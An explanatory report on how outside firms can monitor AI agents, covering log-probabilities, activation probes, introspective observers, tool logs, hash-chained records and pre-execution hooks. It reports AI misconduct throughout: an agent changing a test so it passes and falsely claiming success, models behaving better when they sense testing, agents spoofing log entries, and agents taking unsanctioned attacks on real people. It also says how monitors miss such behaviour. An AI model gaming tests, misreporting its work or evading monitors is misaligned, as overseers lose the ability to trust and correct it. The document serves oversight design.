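Even if the billing agent wrote nothing about why it changed the test, the model computed activations while producing the edit, and a probability for each token in it. Log-probabilities are easy to send and understand, but they only measure how sure the model was. Activations can reveal more, but reading them takes a trained classifier, which may fail on inputs unlike its training examples.

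### Five tokens

Suppose the agent's closing message includes the sentence "All tests now pass." The table splits it into five tokens with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| tests | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| now | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| pass | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| . | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The log-probabilities add up to −2.46, so the model had a probability of about 0.086 of writing exactly this sentence at that point. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI used to compare base models, turns the same sum into an average per token:

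perplexity = exp(2.46/5) ≈ 1.64.

On average, the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.64 equally likely tokens. It was least sure of "now", perhaps because "All tests pass" would have worked just as well. These probabilities don't help a monitor find out whether the agent fixed the billing code, because the tests do pass and the model could be equally sure of the word "pass" after an honest repair.

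An outside firm may get more use out of the log-probabilities of its own monitor. If the monitor is a language model, the firm can ask it whether a run involved cheating and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the one-word answer. With 0.60 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. Another run might score 0.99. Both would get a plain "yes", but with the scores the firm knows to send the second run to a person first. Jev, the commercial monitor in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), returns only a probability of this kind.

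Asking a monitor to write down a score is less precise than using log-probabilities. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), language models rated pieces of agent transcripts from 0 to 100. Different pieces often got the same number, which made it hard to set a threshold precisely. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, Kimi K3 flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless transcripts when the limit allowed 38, so it could have been more sensitive without exceeding the limit. To avoid this problem, a firm needs log-probabilities from whoever runs its monitor's model.

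Log-probabilities also reduce noise in tests. To estimate how often the billing agent would choose to edit the test file, a tester could run it 20 times and count. If the true rate is 55 per cent, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The log-probability of the file name gives the rate directly, for that exact context. This helps less when a run has many steps, because the agent's earlier choices vary too and each leads to a different context. An outsider could not use this method with OpenAI's models, because the file name is part of a tool call.

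Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to detect when the model behind an interface has changed. A monitor's false-alarm rate, measured on one model, may not hold if the provider serves an updated or compressed version under the same name. To check for changes, the monitor's makers can send the same short prompt at regular intervals and record the log-probabilities of the reply. A lasting jump means that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports one change in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025, one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service between June and December, and three in a DeepSeek model at the hosting company Fireworks.

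A jump can occur even if the provider hasn't substituted another model. In one case at another host, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens. Hardware can also shift log-probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which examines whether interfaces serve the models they advertise, compares the log-probabilities of the same 20 opening tokens in different computing environments. A monitoring firm that sees a jump should ask the provider about it and rerun its tests.

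### What confidence leaves out

Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen bad case and S⁻ the score of a randomly chosen good one. In words, it is the chance that the bad case scores higher, with ties counting half. Suppose a monitor gives three bad runs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three good runs 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad run scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

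By this measure, log-probabilities alone can do very well on a narrow task. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint from the user. The monitor had to predict whether a model that followed the hint would have answered differently without it. A simple score measured how narrowly the hinted answer beat the alternative in log-probability, since a narrow margin meant the hint had probably changed the answer. This score reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96.

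The score was much less reliable on examples where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint had mattered, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The models also had to answer with one of two tokens and could not reason first. An agent working on billing software makes hundreds of choices, and few of them are between two tokens.

Log-probabilities also don't reveal mistakes the model is confident about. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates this with artificial streams of tokens. A monitor based on log-probabilities raised an alarm on 63 per cent of the healthy streams, but on only 42 per cent of those that imitated a model stuck in a loop and confidently repeating itself. These streams were a check of the mechanism, not a sample of real failures, but the limit is general, because a measure of how improbable each token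 was cannot flag a token the model gave a probability close to 1. An agent that has settled on cheating may be highly confident in every step, so this kind of monitor could miss it.

### How a linear probe works

A probe tests for something more specific than confidence, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works in four steps.

1. As the model processes a token, one of its layers produces a list of numbers, the vector h. In Beam, a model made by the company Reflection AI, this list has 5,120 entries.
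2. The probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. This sum is w·h. The probe then adds a constant, b.
3. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, so the score is σ(w·h + b).
4. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alert.

If h had only three entries, it might be (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the weights w might be (1.0, 0.5, 1.5). Then w·h is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.0. If b is −2.0, the total is 1.0 and the score is 0.73.

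To train the probe, researchers collect examples and label each one y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it doesn't. They run the examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b to make this loss as small as possible on average, where s is the probe's score:

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

For an example with the property, the loss is 0.11 if the probe scores it 0.9 and 4.61 if the probe scores it 0.01, so training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Researchers then use separate examples to choose the threshold, usually to keep false alarms below some limit.

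The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed h. A linear probe on Beam would need about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 46 billion for Beam itself, which uses about 23 billion parameters for each token.

Sending activations to a probe takes some time. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, and made Beam hold back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once, this reduced Beam's output by 4.8 per cent and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6 per cent.

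A probe also works only on the model it was trained on, because another model's activations encode things differently. An outside firm would have to retrain all its probes whenever the provider released a new model, and would need access to that model's activations to do it.

### Probes in production

Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that its customers use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. The probes are meant to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, so the results are evidence about detecting misuse by people, but not direct evidence about catching an agent that misbehaves on its own.

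A probe produces a score for every token, and its designers must decide how to combine thousands of them. The standard linear probe takes the average. Kramár and colleagues trained one on short prompts, then tested it on harmful requests buried in very long stretches of harmless code. It missed 99 per cent of the requests, because a few harmful lines barely move the average of a long prompt. Taking the peak of a running average cut the misses to under 2 per cent, but this version flagged 75 per cent of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The design they chose takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3 per cent of the buried requests and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts.

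Overall, the selected probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same text, with a weighted error of 2.64 per cent against 2.04 per cent, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 42 per cent of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21 per cent. A combined system, in which the probe sent Flash the 8 per cent of prompts it was unsure about, was cheaper than Flash alone and had a lower error than either, although the uncertainty in these estimates is wide.

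Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on transcripts of agents, which are closer to what a third-party monitor would watch. They split each transcript into pieces and labelled each one separately. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3 reading the text, when both are set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts in a calibration set.

| Measure | Probe on Beam | Kimi K3 reading text |
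|---|---|---|
| Harmful pieces caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless pieces flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful transcripts caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The large gap in the first row is for finding the harmful step, and it shrinks to 1.5 points for detecting whether a transcript contains harm anywhere. A live monitor needs to find the step, ideally before the agent completes it. The probe raised its first alert at or before the first harmful piece in about two-thirds of the harmful transcripts. A researcher who reads transcripts a week later would gain much less from the probe.

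The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on more than a million labelled pieces while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model working from a prompt. At their false-alarm rates on ordinary coding sessions, the probe would raise about 560 false flags in 100,000 runs and Kimi K3 about 30, though Kimi K3 scored whole sessions while the probe scored every token.

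### High scores, unusable alarms

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployer has to pick one, usually where false alarms are rare. Gao tested probes that had to predict whether an agent would obey a planted instruction it had just read in a tool result. One had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in repeated attempts. Another, with a threshold meant to allow 10 per cent, raised false alarms in 18.7 per cent of the test cases.

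Gao considers 38 cases too few to settle the matter. A monitor that used only visible text caught just two of them at the 5 per cent setting, so the task was hard for all the monitors. On two other tasks, adding activations to text features raised detection at the same setting from 38 to 64 per cent for high-stakes requests, and from 61 to 72 per cent for requests the model was going to refuse.

A false alarm is more likely in a longer run. If a probe wrongly fires on 5 per cent of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A provider that offered probe scores to outsiders would therefore need to publish false-alarm rates for whole runs as well as single steps.

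### Is the information already in the text?

A model computes its activations from the text it has processed. Gao points out that a perfect reader with all of that text could therefore predict behaviour at least as well as one with the activations. Real monitors aren't perfect readers, so a probe may still find, with little compute, something that a text monitor misses. The argument also assumes that the monitor has all the text, but the billing company's monitor doesn't, because the provider withholds the reasoning trace. The activations behind the edit depend on what the agent wrote in that trace, so they could give a third-party monitor information that it has no other way to get.

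Using activations from the original run seems to matter less. Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on activations from the original conversations and others on activations from replays, in which the same model processed the same words with different formatting or an added system prompt. The monitors trained on the original activations always did best, but they beat the best alternative by no more than 0.014 AUROC.

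Storing activations for every run would be expensive, since each token produces thousands of numbers. Researchers who study incidents after the fact could instead recompute them by putting a saved transcript through the model again. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* takes this approach with an open-weight agent, and the reruns closely reproduced the original replies. With a closed model, only the provider can do the rerun, and only if it kept the raw trace.

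### Asking the model about itself

Transluce has tried training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. Its November study, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), gives Qwen3.6-27B a third role, the observer, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations but describes the assistant from the outside, and the assistant never receives the observer's output.

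The observer learned from two kinds of question. In one, it saw a prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's reply, and the researchers checked its prediction against five real replies. In the other, a hidden instruction had given the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation. The researchers then tested it on behaviours absent from its training, including flattery, lying under pressure, reward hacking and false claims to have run code.

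| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer role | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training, reporting on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer may have beaten self-report because the researchers could train it purely for accuracy, while the assistant role is also shaped by earlier training to please users. The two outside models in the last row had the same questions and answers but could not use the computation that produced the assistant's replies. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* treats their low scores as evidence that access to a model's internals improves oversight.

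The last row probably exaggerates the benefit. Both models did worse than an outside model without the special training, so learning to predict another model's habits may have hurt their performance. The observer's lead over that outside model is 0.079. The lead disappeared when the methods could reason before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and an outside model, GLM-5.3, scoring 0.822. The researchers suspect the answer format is responsible, because each model had to write down a probability in this version, while the scores in the table come from log-probabilities. They tested only one assistant, with its reasoning switched off, and only 40 cases of reward hacking.

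Even so, a provider could let a customer's monitor question an observer without releasing any activations, because the observer answers in words. But the monitor would have to trust the provider to have trained the observer properly. The observer also shares its weights with the assistant, and according to the study, a misaligned assistant might compromise it.

### Models that recognise tests

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI, argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that outside evaluators can no longer do their job without access to models' internals. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in real use. An evaluator who reads the reasoning trace will notice that a model has recognised the test only if the model mentions it, so a dangerous model could pass.

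The main evidence comes from two results. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. In the second result, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model stated its awareness of being tested at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Anthropic also analysed the model's activations and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent.

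Apollo Research wants evaluators to get raw traces, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. If a lab can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, they should have as much access as the lab's own evaluators unless the lab can show they don't need it.

Apollo evaluates models for the labs and would benefit from this access, but the Mythos figures are hard to dismiss, since a monitor that read only traces would have missed most of the awareness. The o3 experiment supports a narrower request, because it required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which a lab could grant without revealing activations.

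*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much auditors gain from each extra level of access. For lie detection, the researchers trained small classifiers on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave the classifiers the text of a reply, then added a summary of its log-probabilities, and then added activations one layer at a time, starting near the output.

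The first of these layers raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Extra data could not fully make up for missing activations, since the AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations but 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. This supports Apollo's claim that internals matter, but a lab could provide most of the benefit by giving monitors access to a single layer.

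The classifiers did far worse on new kinds of lie. With all the data and every layer available, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on, in which the model had instructions to deceive, to 0.67 on others. In one of the new kinds, the model gave a wrong answer because the user seemed dangerous. On these lies, the classifiers for two of the models were close to chance, and performance peaked with log-probabilities and then declined as Goyal and colleagues added activations. The classifiers had probably learned features specific to the training set-up. Apollo wants activations partly to catch deception that no one has seen before, but these classifiers were weakest on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

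The value of access also depended on the task. Auditors estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently needed more data and computing power, and internals hardly helped. Internals helped much more when auditors had to detect a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the final prediction scored 0.50 on this second test, no better than chance. Both tests used tiny classifiers, but the second is relevant to anyone who has to rely on a provider's account of what its model did.

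None of this rules out granting Apollo's request for evaluators. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed transcripts, whereas an evaluator with deeper access can alter activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. An evaluator working for a few weeks before a release also has time to investigate a strange result. A live monitor must produce a score within seconds, with a known false-alarm rate. Sending it every layer's activations would be costly and would probably improve that score very little.

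### Running an open-weight agent

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the activations without anyone's permission. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) did this for agents built on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using probes that read the model's state just before it called a tool. One probe predicted whether the agent needed the tool, and was right 75.3 per cent of the time on GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent on Gemma. Another rated the risk of the call, with an accuracy of 90.3 per cent on GPT-OSS and 88.5 per cent on Gemma.

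In the billing example, a probe like the second could hold back a risky command before it ran. But accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. If nine calls in ten were low-risk, a probe that labelled every call low-risk would be right 90 per cent of the time. The internal features linked to risk also included signs of password changes and account permissions, which a monitor could often spot in the request's text. A deployer should compare any such probe with a simple text filter before relying on it.

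A deployer that chooses an open-weight model for this freedom gives up some capability, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The gap may not matter for fixing rounding errors in invoices, but it matters a good deal to a company whose agents have to find flaws in its software before attackers with newer models do. The deployer also has to buy or rent hardware. Reflection AI served Beam on four high-end processors in its speed tests, with a fifth for the probe in one version. The deployer must also build and test its own probes, without the monitoring layers that a provider such as OpenAI can put around its models.

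A company can instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, but then the host controls the activations, much as OpenAI or Anthropic does with its own models. Several hosts can offer the same weights, though, so if one refuses to run a customer's probe, the customer can move to another and keep both the agent and the probe.

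## Which tool logs and run records does a monitor need?

Keeping a good tool log is a cheaper way to get evidence without asking a provider than running an open-weight model. When an agent's tools run on the deployer's machines, the program that carries out its tool calls, usually called a harness, can record every call. The billing company's version control system also stores every edit to the code, and its network equipment can log outgoing connections.

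A deployer may learn things from such records before the provider does. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing agents on simulated networks when some of them took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. OpenAI (2026) says it heard about its model's part from AISI on 3 August. AISI had no monitor on the runs themselves, and thinks one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

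### What happens on the provider's side

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for agents, and notes that each company involved sees a different part of a run. The company operating an agent generally has all its outputs, while a flight-booking site sees only the requests it receives. When part of the work runs on the provider's servers, the deployer has only what the interface returns.

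| Event | What the deployer can record | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Search or code execution on the provider's servers | The call, plus any sources or output the interface returns | Connections the code opened, files it changed, results the interface leaves out |
| Sub-agents | Those its own harness starts | Those the provider's system starts, and their instructions |
| Compressed memory | The text before compression, and the summary if it is readable | The contents of an encrypted summary |
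| Safety filters | A reply that stops early, sometimes with a general reason | Which filter fired, and on what text |
| Changes of model or settings | The model name it requested and the name it got back | The exact version, the active filters and any hidden instructions |

Sub-agents can be hard to detect even on the deployer's own machines. Chan and colleagues wrote that no method existed for determining when one agent had created another. A harness can log the sub-agents it starts, but an agent can also write a script that calls a model, and then the log may contain only the command that ran the script.

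By 2025, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces could return a code when a filter cut off a reply. A monitor can count these codes, but if a filter stopped the billing agent four times in an afternoon, the company would also want to know whether the agent had been writing an attack or quoting a comment about security. The monitor also needs to know which filters were on. AISI had turned off the cyberattack filters, so its runs are poor evidence of how often the same models would complete such actions with the filters on.

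Compressed memory matters because an agent may act on a mistake in it for the rest of the run. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work used words such as "persona" and "sim", which misleadingly described real people as simulated. AISI could read the summary, but a deployer whose provider encrypts it would see an agent targeting a stranger and could not find out what information about that person the agent had kept in memory.

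### The fields of a usable record

The table lists what a log should contain and applies it to the failing test. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Field | What a monitor can establish | In the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and scope | Whether an action was part of the job | "Fix the failing test", and the company's rounding rules |
| Call and arguments | What the agent tried to do | Change 120.00 to 119.99 in the test file |
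| Result | What happened, and what the agent knew next | File saved, then all tests passed |
| Time | The order of events, and how long anyone had to step in | Edit at 12:06, four minutes after the agent opened the billing code |
| Model version and settings | Which measured error rates apply | The version the provider served, at low reasoning effort |
| Parent agent | Where the instruction came from | A sub-agent, told to "get the tests passing" |
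| Identity and permissions | Whose account acted, and what it was allowed to do | The developer's account, which can change tests without review |
| Reason for stopping | Whether the agent finished or something cut it off | The agent declared the task complete |
| Proof against tampering | Whether anyone changed the record later | Matching fingerprints, held by the monitoring firm |

With these records, a monitor can infer more about the agent's motive than it could from the edit alone. If the agent opened the rounding rules just before it changed the test, the change is more likely to be an honest correction. If it changed the test after failing twice to fix the billing code, a shortcut is the better explanation. Often the monitor doesn't need to know the motive, because it can read the rounding rules and work out whether 119.99 is right.

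An account name doesn't reliably identify the agent that made a request. During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left where anyone could find it. A monitor whose logs recorded only the account behind each request would have traced those requests to the wrong agent and the wrong lab.

To protect a log against later changes, a deployer can chain its entries together with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

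hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before it. Altering the third entry changes h₃ and every later fingerprint. If the deployer sends the latest fingerprint to its monitoring firm once a minute, the firm can later recompute the chain and detect changes to any entry more than a minute old. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, and agents have already produced such entries.

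### What the Hugging Face investigators lacked

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face drew on transcripts with raw reasoning, a copy of the agents' message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the gaps in this material.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false tool calls. Some agents had found a way to make the log show one command while another ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries, so to catch them an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent can't reach, such as a network log kept on another machine.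 Other agents considered editing the log files in their own workspace, and some recognised that the real record was elsewhere.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available, so METR made its own estimates and checked them against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Recording a time for each action would have made this work unnecessary and added only a few bytes per action. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July, just after the attack had peaked. If each transcript had recorded why the agent stopped, METR might have been able to tell whether the agents had run out of budget or someone had shut them down.

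A log field recording each agent's parent would have missed much of the coordination, because the agents were meant to be working separately. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single agent, which had no formal authority over any of them. METR traced these assignments by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. If agents can communicate with one another, a monitor needs their messages as well as the record of each agent's parent.

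METR also had to check whether its dataset was complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of that selection, and for the third visit OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because some transcripts broke off early or had lost parts when their containers reset. A hired monitor could make the same check by comparing a sample of commits in version control with the tool log.

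According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also had to reconstruct what its agents had done, so some of these gaps were in its own records. Others came from the terms of METR's access. METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and it could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

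### What the Mythos 5 investigators had

The researchers at AISI had better access because the runs were their own. They had unredacted transcripts with full reasoning, and they agreed with Anthropic that a few people on each side could read these while a larger group used redacted copies. Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident. The agent's actions showed it trying to get malicious code past a software maintainer, but in its reasoning it had described him as part of the exercise.

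To judge whether Mythos 5 had good grounds for this, the investigators needed to know what it had seen. When they asked it about the maintainer afterwards, it often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in his repository as a sign that he was a bot, though plenty of human developers keep such a file. It also cited the repository's fit with the theme of the exercise, but it had found the repository by searching for that theme. An investigator can spot that error only if the log includes the search queries.

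The team could also restart the run from the agent's compressed memory just before it submitted its code. They corrected the misleading words, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. This is much stronger evidence than a reading of the original transcript because it shows that the mistaken belief did not fully explain the behaviour. An outsider can repeat such a test only with the exact context, the settings and a model version that the provider still serves.

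AISI suggested that training had favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task, but this remains a hypothesis because AISI lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events, which included unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review.

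A model's full reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as inform it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, during one of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos 5 justified its actions so well that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged them. To check such a justification, a monitor needs facts from outside the model's account, such as a list of the systems in scope and the addresses the agent contacted.

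Anthropic also had trouble finding all the relevant runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while collecting files for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search, including sub-agent logs, found nothing else as serious. Outsiders could notice a missing set themselves if the provider gave them a numbered list of all runs, even without the contents.

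### Common formats

A monitoring firm whose customers use Claude, GPT and Gemini agents can avoid writing a separate log reader for each if the agents' logs share a format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies already use to trace software faults, offers one. It divides a job into "spans", each covering one operation and recording its start time, its end time and the identifier of the span that started it. This covers the time and much of the parentage in the table of fields. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, still under development in 2025, add standard names for the agent, the tool, the arguments and the result. They also have separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered, so a monitor can see a substitution if the provider reports it honestly.

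By the end of 2025, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI could all export records through OpenTelemetry. But OpenTelemetry's conventions make the text of tool arguments and results optional, because it may contain passwords or personal data. A company that logged only the basic fields would know that the billing agent had successfully used an editing tool at 12:06, but not that it had changed 120.00 to 119.99. The standard also can't capture anything a provider doesn't return.

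### Reading a long record

Even a complete log is of little use if the monitor overlooks the step that matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors can find the decisions that a user ought to check, and the evidence for them. It used AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software tasks.

SpecGAP deleted several requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to find where the code had settled a point the document left open. SilentSwap left the document alone and made five changes to the code that contradicted it, all of which passed the existing tests. The billing agent's edit also passed its tests but produced wrong invoices. FeedbackTrace used real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw the session up to that objection and had to identify the decision the user objected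 to.

Eight models took the tests, first with the raw material and then with a version organised by Sun and colleagues' software. The software groups related evidence and links each piece to its source, but makes no judgements. The table gives averages across the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task for the monitor | Raw material | Organised | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identify the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
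| SilentSwap: find the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| SilentSwap: explain what changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: identify the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

With the raw session, the average monitor cited a correct piece of evidence only about half the time. Organising the material helped monitors find changed code much more than it helped them understand the change. Three of the models also did worse on longer sessions, with their average score on the last task falling from 0.67 on the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 on the longest. Sessions across the whole set averaged about 54,000 tokens, while many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long.

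The tests provide little direct evidence about human overseers, because every monitor was a model. But users had eventually noticed the problems in FeedbackTrace, and the monitors missed many of them despite having the same history. SpecGAP and SilentSwap gave monitors the code and the requirements instead of a log of actions, which is a reason to give a hired monitor access to all three.

A model that reads a log may also describe events from the agent's point of view. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, one of the model's summaries did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

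### Stopping an action before it runs

A log helps a live monitor only if someone can act on it in time. A hook is a point at which the harness pauses and runs another program. For a tool call, it works like this:

1. The model requests a call, such as an edit to the test file.
2. Before carrying it out, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the monitor.
3. The monitor allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
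4. The harness acts on the answer, and can return the reason for a refusal to the model.

By the end of 2025, the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor both offered hooks that could block an action. Codex also has hooks, and Sun and colleagues used them to trigger reviews of its plans, changes of approach and conclusions. Without these reviews, Codex failed in five research tasks to tell the user about the main problem, such as validation data that had leaked into training. With them, it disclosed the problem each time. Five chosen cases can't show how often such reviews would interrupt an agent unnecessarily.

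The billing company could set a hook to ask the developer whenever an agent changes an expected value in a test. She would then come back from lunch to a question instead of a false report of success. The company must also decide what happens when the monitor fails. In 2025, Claude Code let a tool call go ahead if the hook crashed with an ordinary error. This keeps developers working, but an agent that can crash the monitor could get past it. Anyone who can edit the hook's settings can also switch it off, so the agent's account should not have that permission.

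A hook also captures only what passes through the harness. If the agent runs a script, the monitor receives the command and may need to read the script to determine what it will do. When the provider hosts the tool, the search or code has usually finished running before the deployer's software is notified. The deployer can turn off hosted tools and supply its own, which is less convenient, or the provider can build a hook into its own servers and let the deployer's monitor respond.

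## Why do labs withhold these signals?

A deployer can keep its own tool log and add its own hooks, but it depends on the provider for reasoning traces, log-probabilities and activations. Labs withhold these signals mainly because rivals could use them to copy the labs' models. Labs can also argue that sharing the signals would distort training, expose private data and help attackers.

### Copying

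To copy a model by distillation, a company sends prompts to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the same text. Often it then gives the student problems with checkable answers and rewards it for solving them. A reasoning trace gives the student more to imitate than a final answer does, because it also shows how the teacher broke the problem down, which approaches it dropped and how it checked its work.

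Log-probabilities add still more. In the failing-test example, the text shows only that the agent chose the test file. A student with the teacher's probabilities could learn that the billing code was a close second, at 0.40 against 0.55. It would do so by minimising

loss = −Σᵥ q(v) log p(v),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for option v and p(v) is the student's. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that authorised distillation, such as a lab shrinking its own model, can draw on the teacher's internal probabilities and activations. Outsiders usually have only the outputs, which makes reasoning traces a prime target.

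Labs present copying as a danger to the public as well as to their profits. A student model can learn its teacher's skill at finding software flaws without learning to refuse attackers, and if its makers publish the weights, nobody can take the skill back. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that copying undermines US limits on selling advanced chips to China. The US government has accepted much of this case. An April 2026 White House memorandum, quoted in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly based in China.

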